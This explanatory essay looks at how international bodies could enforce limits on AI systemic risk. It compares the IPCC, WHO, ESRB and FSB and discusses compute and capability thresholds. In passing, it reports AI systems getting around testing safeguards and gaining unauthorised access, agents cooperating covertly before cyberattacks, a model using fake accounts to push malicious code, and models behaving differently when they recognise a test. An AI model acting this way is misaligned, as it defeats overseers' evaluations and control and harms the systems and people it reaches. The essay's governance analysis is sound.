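# Enforcement Tools for International Bodies That Assess AI Systemic Risk

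## International bodies, AI systemic risk and what enforcement means

International bodies are organisations or standing forums that states set up for work they cannot do well alone, such as keeping air travel safe or monitoring nuclear material. During 2026, several governments and the Secretary-General of the United Nations called for something similar for artificial intelligence. They are mainly worried about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Such a body could estimate how dangerous a model is, agree limits with its member states, or inspect a developer's records. Enforcement is what then happens to a state or company that breaches a limit. The proposals as of early December 2026 go into some detail on testing and standards, but none, as published or reported so far, specifies a consequence for a breach.

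### Systemic risk, from banks to AI models

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) traces its history to the Great Depression and its formalization to economists in the 1980s and 1990s. Banks lend to one another, so when one fails, its creditors may be unable to pay their own debts. In 2008 the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz defined systemic risk in roughly those terms, as the probability that one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. An older definition, by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, is the probability that a whole system breaks down rather than just some of its parts. Under either definition, the size of the first loss matters less than how far it spreads, so a small bank that many others depend on can pose more systemic risk than a large one whose losses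 stop with its shareholders.

EU legislators extended the term "systemic risk" to AI late in the drafting of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, after ChatGPT had forced them to address general-purpose models. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) sets out three requirements in the Act's definition, Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU's internal market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread along the value chain, the sequence of firms that build products on the model and sell them. In practice, regulators rely heavily on a computing threshold, presuming high-impact capabilities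 in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

This definition suits an international body only in part. Hacker and colleagues object that research on finance looked for systemic risk in the interaction between institutions, whereas the Act ties it to the capabilities of individual models. A modest AI system deep inside critical infrastructure could fall outside the definition, while an enormous model that hardly anyone relies on falls inside. They also criticise the restriction to the EU market, which a world body would plainly have to drop. Carey objects that financial systemic risk arises within a system that economists know well, with documented cases such as the crisis of 2008, but much of the risk from AI comes from the way a model interacts with society, and remains speculative and diffuse. This makes it hard to attach penalties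 to AI risk, because there is no agreed way to measure damage to a democratic process as an auditor measures a bank's losses.

For international purposes, systemic risk is best understood as the risk of harm that spreads from one firm or state through connected systems and across borders. This definition drops the EU AI Act's focus on the EU market and the most advanced models, and requires the harm to cross a border.

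AI risk can easily meet that condition. Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, was asked to suppose that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) from a foreign frontier AI company hacks a bank in Barbados. Asked whether the company should have to pay, and whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency, she answered yes to both, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica. In such a case, the money goes missing in Barbados, but the model may be running in a data centre in a second country, under the control of a company in a third. The bank's supervisor can give orders to the bank, but has no authority to inspect the model, demand a repair or make the company pay. The government that does have this authority has lost nothing and may be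 in no hurry to act.

If the affected bank then failed to pay banks elsewhere, this would be systemic risk in the original, financial sense. On 1 September 2026 the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries coordinate their financial regulators, warned G20 banking leaders about the cyber risks of frontier AI, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

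### Five jobs that proposals run together

Much of the confusion about what an AI body could do comes from treating five different jobs as one. They are easier to tell apart in an imaginary case where a developer has a new model and there are signs that it can hack into banks without human help.

1. **Assessing risk.** Experts test the model and estimate how likely a successful attack is and how much damage would follow. They produce an opinion.
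2. **Setting a standard.** States agree that no developer may release a model above a certain score on those tests unless specified safeguards are in place. The score is a risk threshold, an agreed level at which a duty or a consequence begins.
3. **Verifying.** Inspectors read the developer's records or run the tests again, to check whether the safeguards exist and work.
4. **Making a finding.** The body formally concludes that this developer, or the state responsible for it, is in breach.
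5. **Imposing a consequence.** Someone collects a fine, withdraws a licence or closes a market to the model.

A developer is in breach if its model scores above the threshold and the developer has not met the duties this triggers. If the required safeguards are in place, the developer has complied despite the high score.

Each job in the list can exist without the ones below it. For instance, the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issues assessments that carry no penalty. Verifying and making a finding are easy to confuse because both look like fact-finding. An inspector can report that a safeguard was missing without obliging any government to act. A finding applies a rule to a named party, and states are much more reluctant to let an outside body do that to them or their companies.

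Enforcement power is the legal authority to impose a consequence on an addressee (the state or company at which the body directs its measure) that has not agreed to that particular consequence at the time. A state that joins a treaty consents in a general way to the penalties it contains, and a body with enforcement power does not need the state's consent again when it imposes one. If the addressee can still decline at that point, the measure is a request, however stern the wording.

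Few designers will get that much for an international body, so indirect enforcement deserves attention. In indirect enforcement, the body makes the finding, and states, national regulators or markets impose the consequence. Markets do this when, for example, lenders and customers leave a firm after an adverse finding. Indirect enforcement is only as strong as the duty or motive of these others to act. A body whose conclusions oblige nobody to act and trigger no consequence is advisory.

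### Bodies answer to states, but companies build the models

An international body has only the powers that states grant it, usually in a treaty and after long bargaining over the wording. If it exceeds those powers, its members are likely to ignore it. A state that has not joined the agreement, called a non-party, has no obligations under it.

Most international bodies also direct their decisions at states, but companies build frontier models. Such a body can normally reach a company only through its member states. The treaty obliges members to regulate developers, each member passes a law, and a national regulator applies it to the firm. This process can fail if a parliament delays the law or a regulator doesn't enforce it. If the developer's home state is not a party to the treaty, it has no obligation under it to regulate the developer, and the members can act only on what enters their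 own territory. The EU is the main exception, since it can penalise companies directly under the AI Act.

At the summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that power once shifted among countries but is now moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", allAfrica reported. He said the UN and other post-war institutions are not adequately equipped for this change.

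One way to shorten the relay is to have companies sign alongside governments, as Emmanuel Macron, the French President, tried in Paris on 9 November 2026. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training. But they agreed to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under the oversight of those same authorities, so the relay still runs through national authorities. The signatories also undertook to explore whether a joint mechanism for handling incidents would help.

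The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits. The missing limits are the more basic defect because, even if a penalty were added later, signatories could not breach a limit they had not agreed on.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

Political interest in AI is high. At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

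The most developed request for a new institution is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. Its 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They asked companies for safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to look into founding an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when models cross capability thresholds.

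Of the five jobs, the request covers standards and part of verification, since it would enable verification but not carry it out. It does not cover the finding or the jobs that follow. Crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting, but the states at that meeting would need powers from elsewhere to act against a developer. Testing is also "mandatory" only if a company that skips it faces consequences, and the leaders left those to be worked out.

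Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken with G7 counterparts about an international "technology stability board" to evaluate models before their release, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had said the week before that a body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense. The public account of the plan does not cover whether the board could hold back a model. If it could only publish its concerns about a dangerous model, it would be assessing risk without the power to enforce its findings.

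Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He was speaking at the Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. He asked them to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall in a successor's term. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the September Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global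 South, by Xinhua's account.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing organisation, is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 has no founding treaty and cannot legally bind its members, so the compact would need national statutes or a later treaty to become binding. Business Quarter reported in *Britain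 prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Britain plans to seek the international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Any indirect enforcement through such a law would therefore come later.

The missing signatories are a bigger problem than the drafting. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call as of 22 September. Britain, France and Japan have since signed the Paris Declaration, which cites the Call as groundwork. Counts of the Paris signatories vary. The Dutch government's list had nine heads of state and government and nine companies, while two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 leaders and 11 from AI companies. When the declaration came out, Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it.

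The US position is harder to read than China's. In February Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted in EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). Yet the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion in Paris. China has been warmer in tone. After Carney met President Xi Jinping on 17 November, the Canadian government said that the two countries would strengthen cooperation on global AI governance, but it named no coordinating body and gave no timetable. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the British effort needs the support of both powers. Enforcement needs it even more, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in one country or the other, and a treaty can reach those companies only through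 their governments.

The Call, the Paris Declaration and the British announcement of the compact set out no consequences, and press accounts of the Canadian board and of Guterres's framework mention none. In the announcement of the compact, however, the Prime Minister's Office promised a domestic cyber security bill that will require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with "tougher fines for those who cut corners".

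The only consequences anyone proposed that autumn were in speeches at Bridgetown. Macron argued in a video message that access to markets should be conditional on agreement to the Paris principles. Mottley wanted the power to switch a model off to be "a condition of the sale". Governments control what people may sell in their territory, so neither idea requires a new institution. But the effect of such conditions depends on the size of the market. A frontier developer could lose Barbados as a customer with little effect on its business, which gives small states a reason to want the conditions set jointly.

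## How to tell whether a body can enforce or only advise

If states jointly set market conditions for AI, they will need a body to decide when a developer has failed to meet them. A body's name does not reliably show whether it could do this. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a global emergency, but it cannot force a government to close an airport. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is not based on a treaty, yet it helped shape rules that apply to banks around the world.

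Four questions, put to a body's founding document, bring out most of the difference:

1. May the body make a finding about a named addressee?
2. Must the addressee respond?
3. Does a consequence follow without the addressee's fresh consent?
4. Does anyone else have a duty, or at least the authority, to act on the finding?

A body has enforcement power if its finding triggers a consequence without fresh consent. If the finding instead obliges others to act, the body enforces indirectly. A finding that only permits others to act is much weaker, since they can ignore it. Some bodies can only name an addressee and demand an answer. This is an "act or explain" system, in which the addressee must follow a recommendation or give reasons for not following it. If all four answers are no, the body is advisory.

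Wording can determine whether a body can enforce or only advise. In treaties and UN resolutions, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "should", "invites" and "encourages" leave the choice open. Voting rules matter just as much. If a body decides by consensus, a member can block a finding about itself, so the power to make findings is of little use against the members most likely to warrant one.

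### Two scientific panels

People who want a scientific body for AI usually have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. For the IPCC, the answer to all four questions is no. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988 to assess published research on the climate, and its governing principles say its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy". IPCC authors can estimate how far the world's emissions must fall to meet a temperature goal, but they cannot find that a particular government has broken its promises, and no government has to reply to what they write.

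Governments nevertheless help to choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it and who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, says that an assessment cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

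An AI panel on that schedule would describe models that nobody used any more, so the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports every year. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the panel, requires it to synthesise existing research in an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report". The panel may add briefs on particular themes, but military AI is outside its remit. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer, and must disclose conflicts of interest.

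The Secretary-General recommended the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia, China and European states voted in favour (Euronews, 2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist.

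The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence released its first publication on 1 July 2026. The *Preliminary Report* describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". The panel is due to publish thematic briefs and a full annual report next, according to CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

The resolution does not let the panel make findings about a named state or company or demand a developer's records, and nobody has to answer its reports. The Assembly comes closest to requiring follow-up where it "encourages" UN agencies to consider the panel's work, but this applies only to helping countries build their AI capacity. The answer to all four questions is therefore no, as it is for the IPCC.

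The panel's future is also less secure than the IPCC's. Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington notes that the members' terms run until 11 February 2029. But the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Governments that dislike the early reports will have a chance to object while the same experts are still serving.

### Emergency declarations by the World Health Organization

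WHO's powers in an emergency come from the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state. The Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting an expert committee and the government of the affected country, which can object but has no veto. But the decision concerns an event and does not establish that anyone broke a rule. The Director-General issues recommendations with the decision, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice".

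The Regulations do require a state to give WHO its public health reasons if it goes further than WHO advises and significantly disrupts international travel or trade by doing so. WHO can ask the state to reconsider, but the state can refuse. A state that does less than WHO advises has no matching duty to explain.

On 30 January 2020 the Director-General of WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, and WHO advised against restrictions on travel. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China. Governments took the danger seriously but ignored the advice, and the restrictions harmed the country where the outbreak had begun. A body that declared AI emergencies could face the same problem. If other states respond by cutting off the country that reported an incident, the next country to have one has a reason not to report it.

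### Act or explain at the European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) meets more of the tests for enforcement power. The European Union created it by regulation in 2010, after the financial crisis, to monitor risks to the whole financial system. It can address recommendations to a named member state, a national authority, an EU agency, the European Central Bank or the European Commission. These are all public bodies, so the ESRB can reach a bank only through them.

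An ESRB recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so no government can block it alone, and it must include a timeline. The addressee "shall communicate" what it has done and "shall substantiate any inaction". If the ESRB decides that the addressee has neither followed the recommendation nor justified its inaction, it confidentially informs the European Parliament, the Council (where the member states' governments sit) and the relevant EU financial authorities. The ESRB can make a recommendation public by another two-thirds vote if it has told the Council early enough for governments to react. If the recommendation is public, Parliament may invite the ESRB's chair to present its decision about the addressee, and the addressee may ask to take part in an exchange of views.

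The procedure ends there. The ESRB cannot fine or overrule the addressee, and the regulation does not let anyone else do so because of the ESRB's decision. A finance ministry willing to face an uncomfortable hearing can therefore continue as before.

### The Financial Stability Board's borrowed powers

The FSB's formal powers are weaker still. Its charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations" (Financial Stability Board, 2012, Article 23). Members nevertheless commit to implement international financial standards and to undergo periodic peer reviews, in which other members examine how a country has applied a standard. The reviewers draw on public assessments by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, among other evidence. The FSB reports on how well members keep these commitments. But its plenary adopts reports by consensus, so a member can in principle hold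 up a report about itself.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) relies on its members to enforce its standards because it lacks the legal powers to do so itself. Its members include the finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators of 24 countries and jurisdictions. They agree on a standard in the FSB or one of the specialised bodies it coordinates, then write it into national rules. A bank that ignores those rules faces penalties from its national regulator. The requirement for the largest banks to hold extra capital is enforced this way. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, also relies on national authorities to apply them.

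A body can have more effect than its founding document provides for, because other treaties and national laws may attach consequences to its work. Anyone judging a proposal should look for such provisions too.

| Body | Finding about a named addressee? | Must the addressee respond? | Consequence without fresh consent? | Duty or authority for others to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | No | No | No | None under its own rules |
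| UN scientific panel on AI | No | No | No | None; the Assembly encourages UN agencies to consider its work |
| WHO (emergency declarations) | Declares an emergency, but not a breach | Only if a state disrupts travel or trade more than WHO advises | No | No duty; states may act under their own laws |
| ESRB | Yes, by majority vote | Yes: act or explain | No | Parliament may hold a hearing on a public case |
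| FSB | Yes, but by consensus | Members commit to peer review, without legal force | No | None under the charter; national regulators act under their own laws |

None of the five bodies can impose a consequence itself. The ESRB does better on these questions, but the FSB has probably changed more conduct because its members can put what they agree on into force.

That advantage shrinks when the subject is AI. The FSB's warning about frontier models was a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also Governor of the Bank of England. He called on jurisdictions to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment", according to the Financial Stability Board's press release of 31 August, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). The release identifies no country as being at fault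 and sets no deadline for a reply. The FSB was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Its members can tell a bank to prepare for attacks or to depend less on one supplier, but few of them have any authority over the release of a model. The technology stability board that Canada has discussed with the G7 would have the same gap unless it included authorities with power over AI developers.

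### How advice changes conduct

Advisory bodies change what governments do, mainly by producing things that other people can use. The simplest of these is an agreed set of facts. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres described the AI panel as helping to close "the AI knowledge gap". When every government relies on its own experts, or on a developer's, a state that wants to avoid a limit can always dispute the measurement. A shared assessment makes this harder, though a determined government will still do it.

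Sometimes a body with more authority makes an advisory body's guidance compulsory. The parties to the Paris Agreement decided that each country must use the IPCC's guidelines when it counts its greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC had no power to order this itself. An AI panel's test for dangerous capabilities could become compulsory in the same way if states wrote it into a treaty or a law.

Advice can also influence which goals governments debate and adopt. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting global warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Governments soon used that year in national targets, including the one Britain wrote into law in 2019.

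In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court went further and upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. That figure was the low end of a range that the IPCC had published for developed countries in 2007. The state's duty to protect people from climate change came from the European Convention on Human Rights, and the judges used the IPCC's work to help decide how much protection was enough. A court could use an assessment of a frontier model in this way only if the developer or the state already owed somebody a legal duty.

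Embarrassment is the least dependable of these routes. It works on a government if voters hear about the criticism and care, or on a firm that has to borrow if its lenders do. The ESRB keeps some of its recommendations confidential, which spares the addressee most of the pressure. Confidentiality has a purpose in banking, because a public warning can start the panic it is meant to prevent. That reason applies to few AI cases, although publishing the details of an unfixed weakness could help attackers.

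### What the European compliance grades measure

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) grades how well addressees comply with its recommendations, and the grades appear excellent. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2025) lists 29 of 34 authorities as "fully compliant" on monitoring risks in commercial property and the other five as "largely compliant". Every authority was also fully or largely compliant with the guidance on countercyclical buffers, which are reserves that banks build up in good times, according to A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024). Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB compliance report on the establishment of EU-SCICF* (2025) covers preparations to coordinate the response to a major cyber incident, and reports that all addressees of that part were "largely compliant".

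The grades can be high even when authorities have rarely done what a recommendation asks. One recommendation asked national authorities to exchange information about bank branches whose head offices are abroad. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) lists 28 of 31 authorities as "fully compliant" and the other three as having "sufficiently explained" their inaction. Yet the assessors found only two cases between 2021 and 2024 in which authorities had exchanged such information for the intended purpose. Four authorities took part in those cases, and the other 27 had neither sent nor received a request.

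This is possible because a good explanation for not acting earns 1 point, the same as full compliance. "Largely compliant" earns 0.75, and a weighted average of 0.90 or more counts as "fully compliant" overall. The ESRB had asked the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, to issue guidelines and to monitor the exchanges. The agency issued no guidelines but explained why, which earned 1 point at a weight of 70%, and its monitoring earned 0.75 at a weight of 30%. Its total of 0.925 counted as "fully compliant" without the guidelines, the ESRB's main request.

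In the property exercise, the ESRB had recommended that the European Commission propose a law on property statistics and develop the methods for collecting them. By the assessment date the Commission had not proposed the law, although it planned to. The assessors judged this part "largely compliant" in content, but a quarter of the marks were for acting proportionately and reporting to the ESRB, and the Commission got all of those. Its overall score works out at about 0.91, one grade higher than the 0.875 it would have got on content alone.

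Some of the explanations were reasonable. An authority that already has the information it needs should not ask for it again just to improve its grade, and the assessors agreed with the banking agency that more guidelines would have been redundant. The assessors followed the regulation, which lets addressees explain instead of acting, so the headline figures are not evidence that 28 authorities changed their behaviour. The process also favours addressees. Assessors come from the national authorities, though they do not grade their own, and they invited addressees with low provisional grades to supply more information. The European Systemic Risk Board records that all those addressees ended up with better grades.

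The recommendations on housing give a better idea of real influence. In December 2021 the ESRB told Germany and Austria to deal with growing risks in their mortgage markets. Austria brought in legally binding limits on borrowers but did not follow the ESRB's recommendation on capital. Germany activated measures that make banks hold more capital but did not impose the recommended cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the property. The assessors accepted the reasons for these omissions, and the European Systemic Risk Board's *Compliance report* (2024) grades both countries "fully compliant". The grades don't show how much the two governments would have done without the ESRB.

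Warnings, which tell a government about a danger but do not require a reply, seem to have done less. In 2016 the ESRB warned eight countries about their housing markets. By 2019 it had concluded that six still had not dealt with the risks sufficiently, and it moved on to recommendations. That is a poor record, though house prices also depend on interest rates and other factors, so the warnings may have helped without being enough.

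*Inaction in Macro-prudential Supervision* (Schammo, 2019) examines "inaction bias", the supposed tendency of financial authorities to prefer doing nothing when they could use a tool against systemic risk. A cap on mortgages annoys buyers and banks immediately, while its benefit is avoiding a crisis that might never have happened anyway. A government holding back a profitable AI model would be in much the same position. A duty to explain at least makes the government write down its reasons for waiting, which an inquiry or court can examine if the harm occurs.

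### Whether a scientific panel should stay advisory

The main reason to keep scientists away from penalties is that penalties would put them under pressure over what they write. If one sentence in an assessment could close a market to a company, the company and its government would fight over that sentence. Governments already go through the IPCC's summaries line by line, even though the summaries carry no penalty. Oweke writes that in the negotiations on the UN's AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding it, while countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Neither side would probably have left the text to 40 experts if the reports had triggered sanctions.

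An advisory mandate also makes broad participation easier. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations. The United States later voted against the list of members, but the panel still includes Martha Palmer of the United States, along with Jian Wang of China, because members do not represent their governments. A treaty with penalties might deter some states from joining, and its expert committee could then lose access to their scientists and data.

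A panel without enforcement powers is not necessarily independent, though. Developers care what a UN panel writes about their products even if no penalty follows. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The resolution does not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure. The Assembly also encourages the private sector to support the panel, including through voluntary contributions, which donors must disclose publicly.

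Critics argue that such a panel records the danger but does nothing about it. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half. They might have risen faster without the IPCC, but the problem remains unsolved. According to IPS (2026), the AI panel's early message was that AI is advancing far faster than governments' capacity to regulate it, but governments had no obligation to act on that message.

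The charge is fair, but it is a reason to place duties on governments, not to let the scientists impose penalties. States could agree, for instance, that each government with a frontier developer on its territory must respond in writing to the panel's main conclusions within 90 days. They could also agree that if the panel reports a capability above an agreed threshold, a separate body must decide whether anyone is in breach. The EU divides the roles this way for AI. Its scientific panel can send alerts to the European Commission, which has the power to act. The scientists would again face some pressure once anything depended on their conclusions. A duty to reply would probably create the least pressure, and no government owes the UN panel even a reply today.

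### Signs that a watchdog is only a panel

Politicians often call a new body a watchdog before anyone has drafted its powers. The quickest way to tell whether it can enforce is to check the last step in its procedure. If that step is a published concern, an exchange of views or, as in the September Call, a meeting of governments, the body can only advise, unless another law provides for enforcement after that.

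Another test is whether the body can write about specific companies. An assessment of "frontier AI" or "the industry" places no obligation on anyone. Some bodies can name a company but need its agreement before they publish, or let it remove, with no outside check, whatever it considers confidential. This gives the company considerable control over what the public learns.

Another useful test is what happens when an addressee does not reply. The ESRB's addressees have a legal duty to report, but when the assessors began work on the bank branches, six national authorities, the Commission and the European Banking Authority had not sent in their forms. The assessors wrote to ask for them. A body with more authority would have a rule for missing replies, such as treating them as a failure to comply or passing the case to someone with power to demand the documents.

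A body's funding and access to evidence also help show whether it can enforce. The UN panel's secretariat has to work "within existing resources", and the panel's task is to synthesise research that already exists. That may be enough for an annual survey of the science, but not for proving that a developer had removed a safeguard, because the evidence would be in records that the developer has no duty to hand over.

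If the body already exists, its past cases may be more informative than its charter. A reader can look for a case in which a government or company opposed a finding the body published about it, and check what that government or company then had to do.

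## Defining and proving a breach

A company that contests a finding usually starts with the wording of the rule. Before a breach can have consequences, the rule must specify who owes the duty, what number or event triggers it, who measures that and how, and what that party must then do. The rule also has to be public. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026) that by mid-August 2026 the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but was not releasing it. Unless such a framework is published, other governments cannot tell whether a developer has met it.

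*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without approval is fairly easy to define this way because copying is an identifiable act. A ban on "power-seeking" is much harder to define because it is unclear whether it would cover, for example, a system that obtains extra computing power to finish a user's task.

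The rule must also specify who has to prove what, because the evidence about AI is often inconclusive. The OECD post puts the burden of proof on developers, as nuclear regulators do with plant operators, but concedes that many developers of current language models probably could not meet it. A workable compromise is to require the developer to prove before release that its safeguards work, and the body to prove a breach before anyone imposes a penalty.

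### Computing power used in training

Most existing laws start with computing power because it is physical and countable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's 10^25, and includes operations used for later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold as California.

Treaty proposals set very different thresholds for training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals whose rules start at 10^21 FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10^23 (Tolga Bilge), 10^24 (Robert Trager and colleagues) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI). Bilge would also ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes audits models above a threshold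 and can pause their development.

Some later proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that a 2025 plan by Miotti and others would require a licence for training from 10^25 FLOP and ban it above 10^27. The licensing threshold is ten thousand times higher than the starting threshold Miotti proposed two years earlier. But another 2025 proposal, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would start monitoring at 10^22 and ban training above 10^24, so there are still no agreed thresholds for a treaty to adopt.

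In practice, developers measure themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's rules and the since-revoked 2023 US reporting order both relied on companies' self-reported figures. Cloud providers' billing records offer a check on developers who rent their chips, but not on those who own them. A developer can also stay under the threshold by splitting training between providers or by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

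Compute thresholds go out of date quickly. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, which is the difference between the European and Californian thresholds. A threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models therefore has to keep rising. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a threshold meant to catch a particular danger has to keep falling. A treaty should specify which purpose its threshold serves, and should put the number in an annex that members can change by majority vote without ratifying a new text.

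### Measured capability

A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined it with extensive access to the company's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but calls it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. A treaty body would have difficulty acting on that finding, because it would have to decide whether the threshold had been crossed.

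METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found it doubling about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks. But METR has to estimate how long each task takes people, and this varies from person to person. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours could then be measured at anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours. If the legal limit were 24 hours, a developer whose model measured above it could argue that the true horizon was below it. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation,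 so the measure is better at showing how fast AI is advancing than at showing whether a particular model has exceeded a limit.

Testing needs access to the model, which the developer controls unless the law provides otherwise. A developer can influence the score through its choice of prompts and tools. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic both found that some newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, but disagree about whether this was because training had improved the models or because the models had recognised the test.

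Even an honest high score may be weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be useless to a novice trying to build a weapon. Righetti would rather run a controlled trial with non-experts. That would be much more persuasive, but it would be slow, and a new model might be released before it finished.

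### Estimated probability of harm

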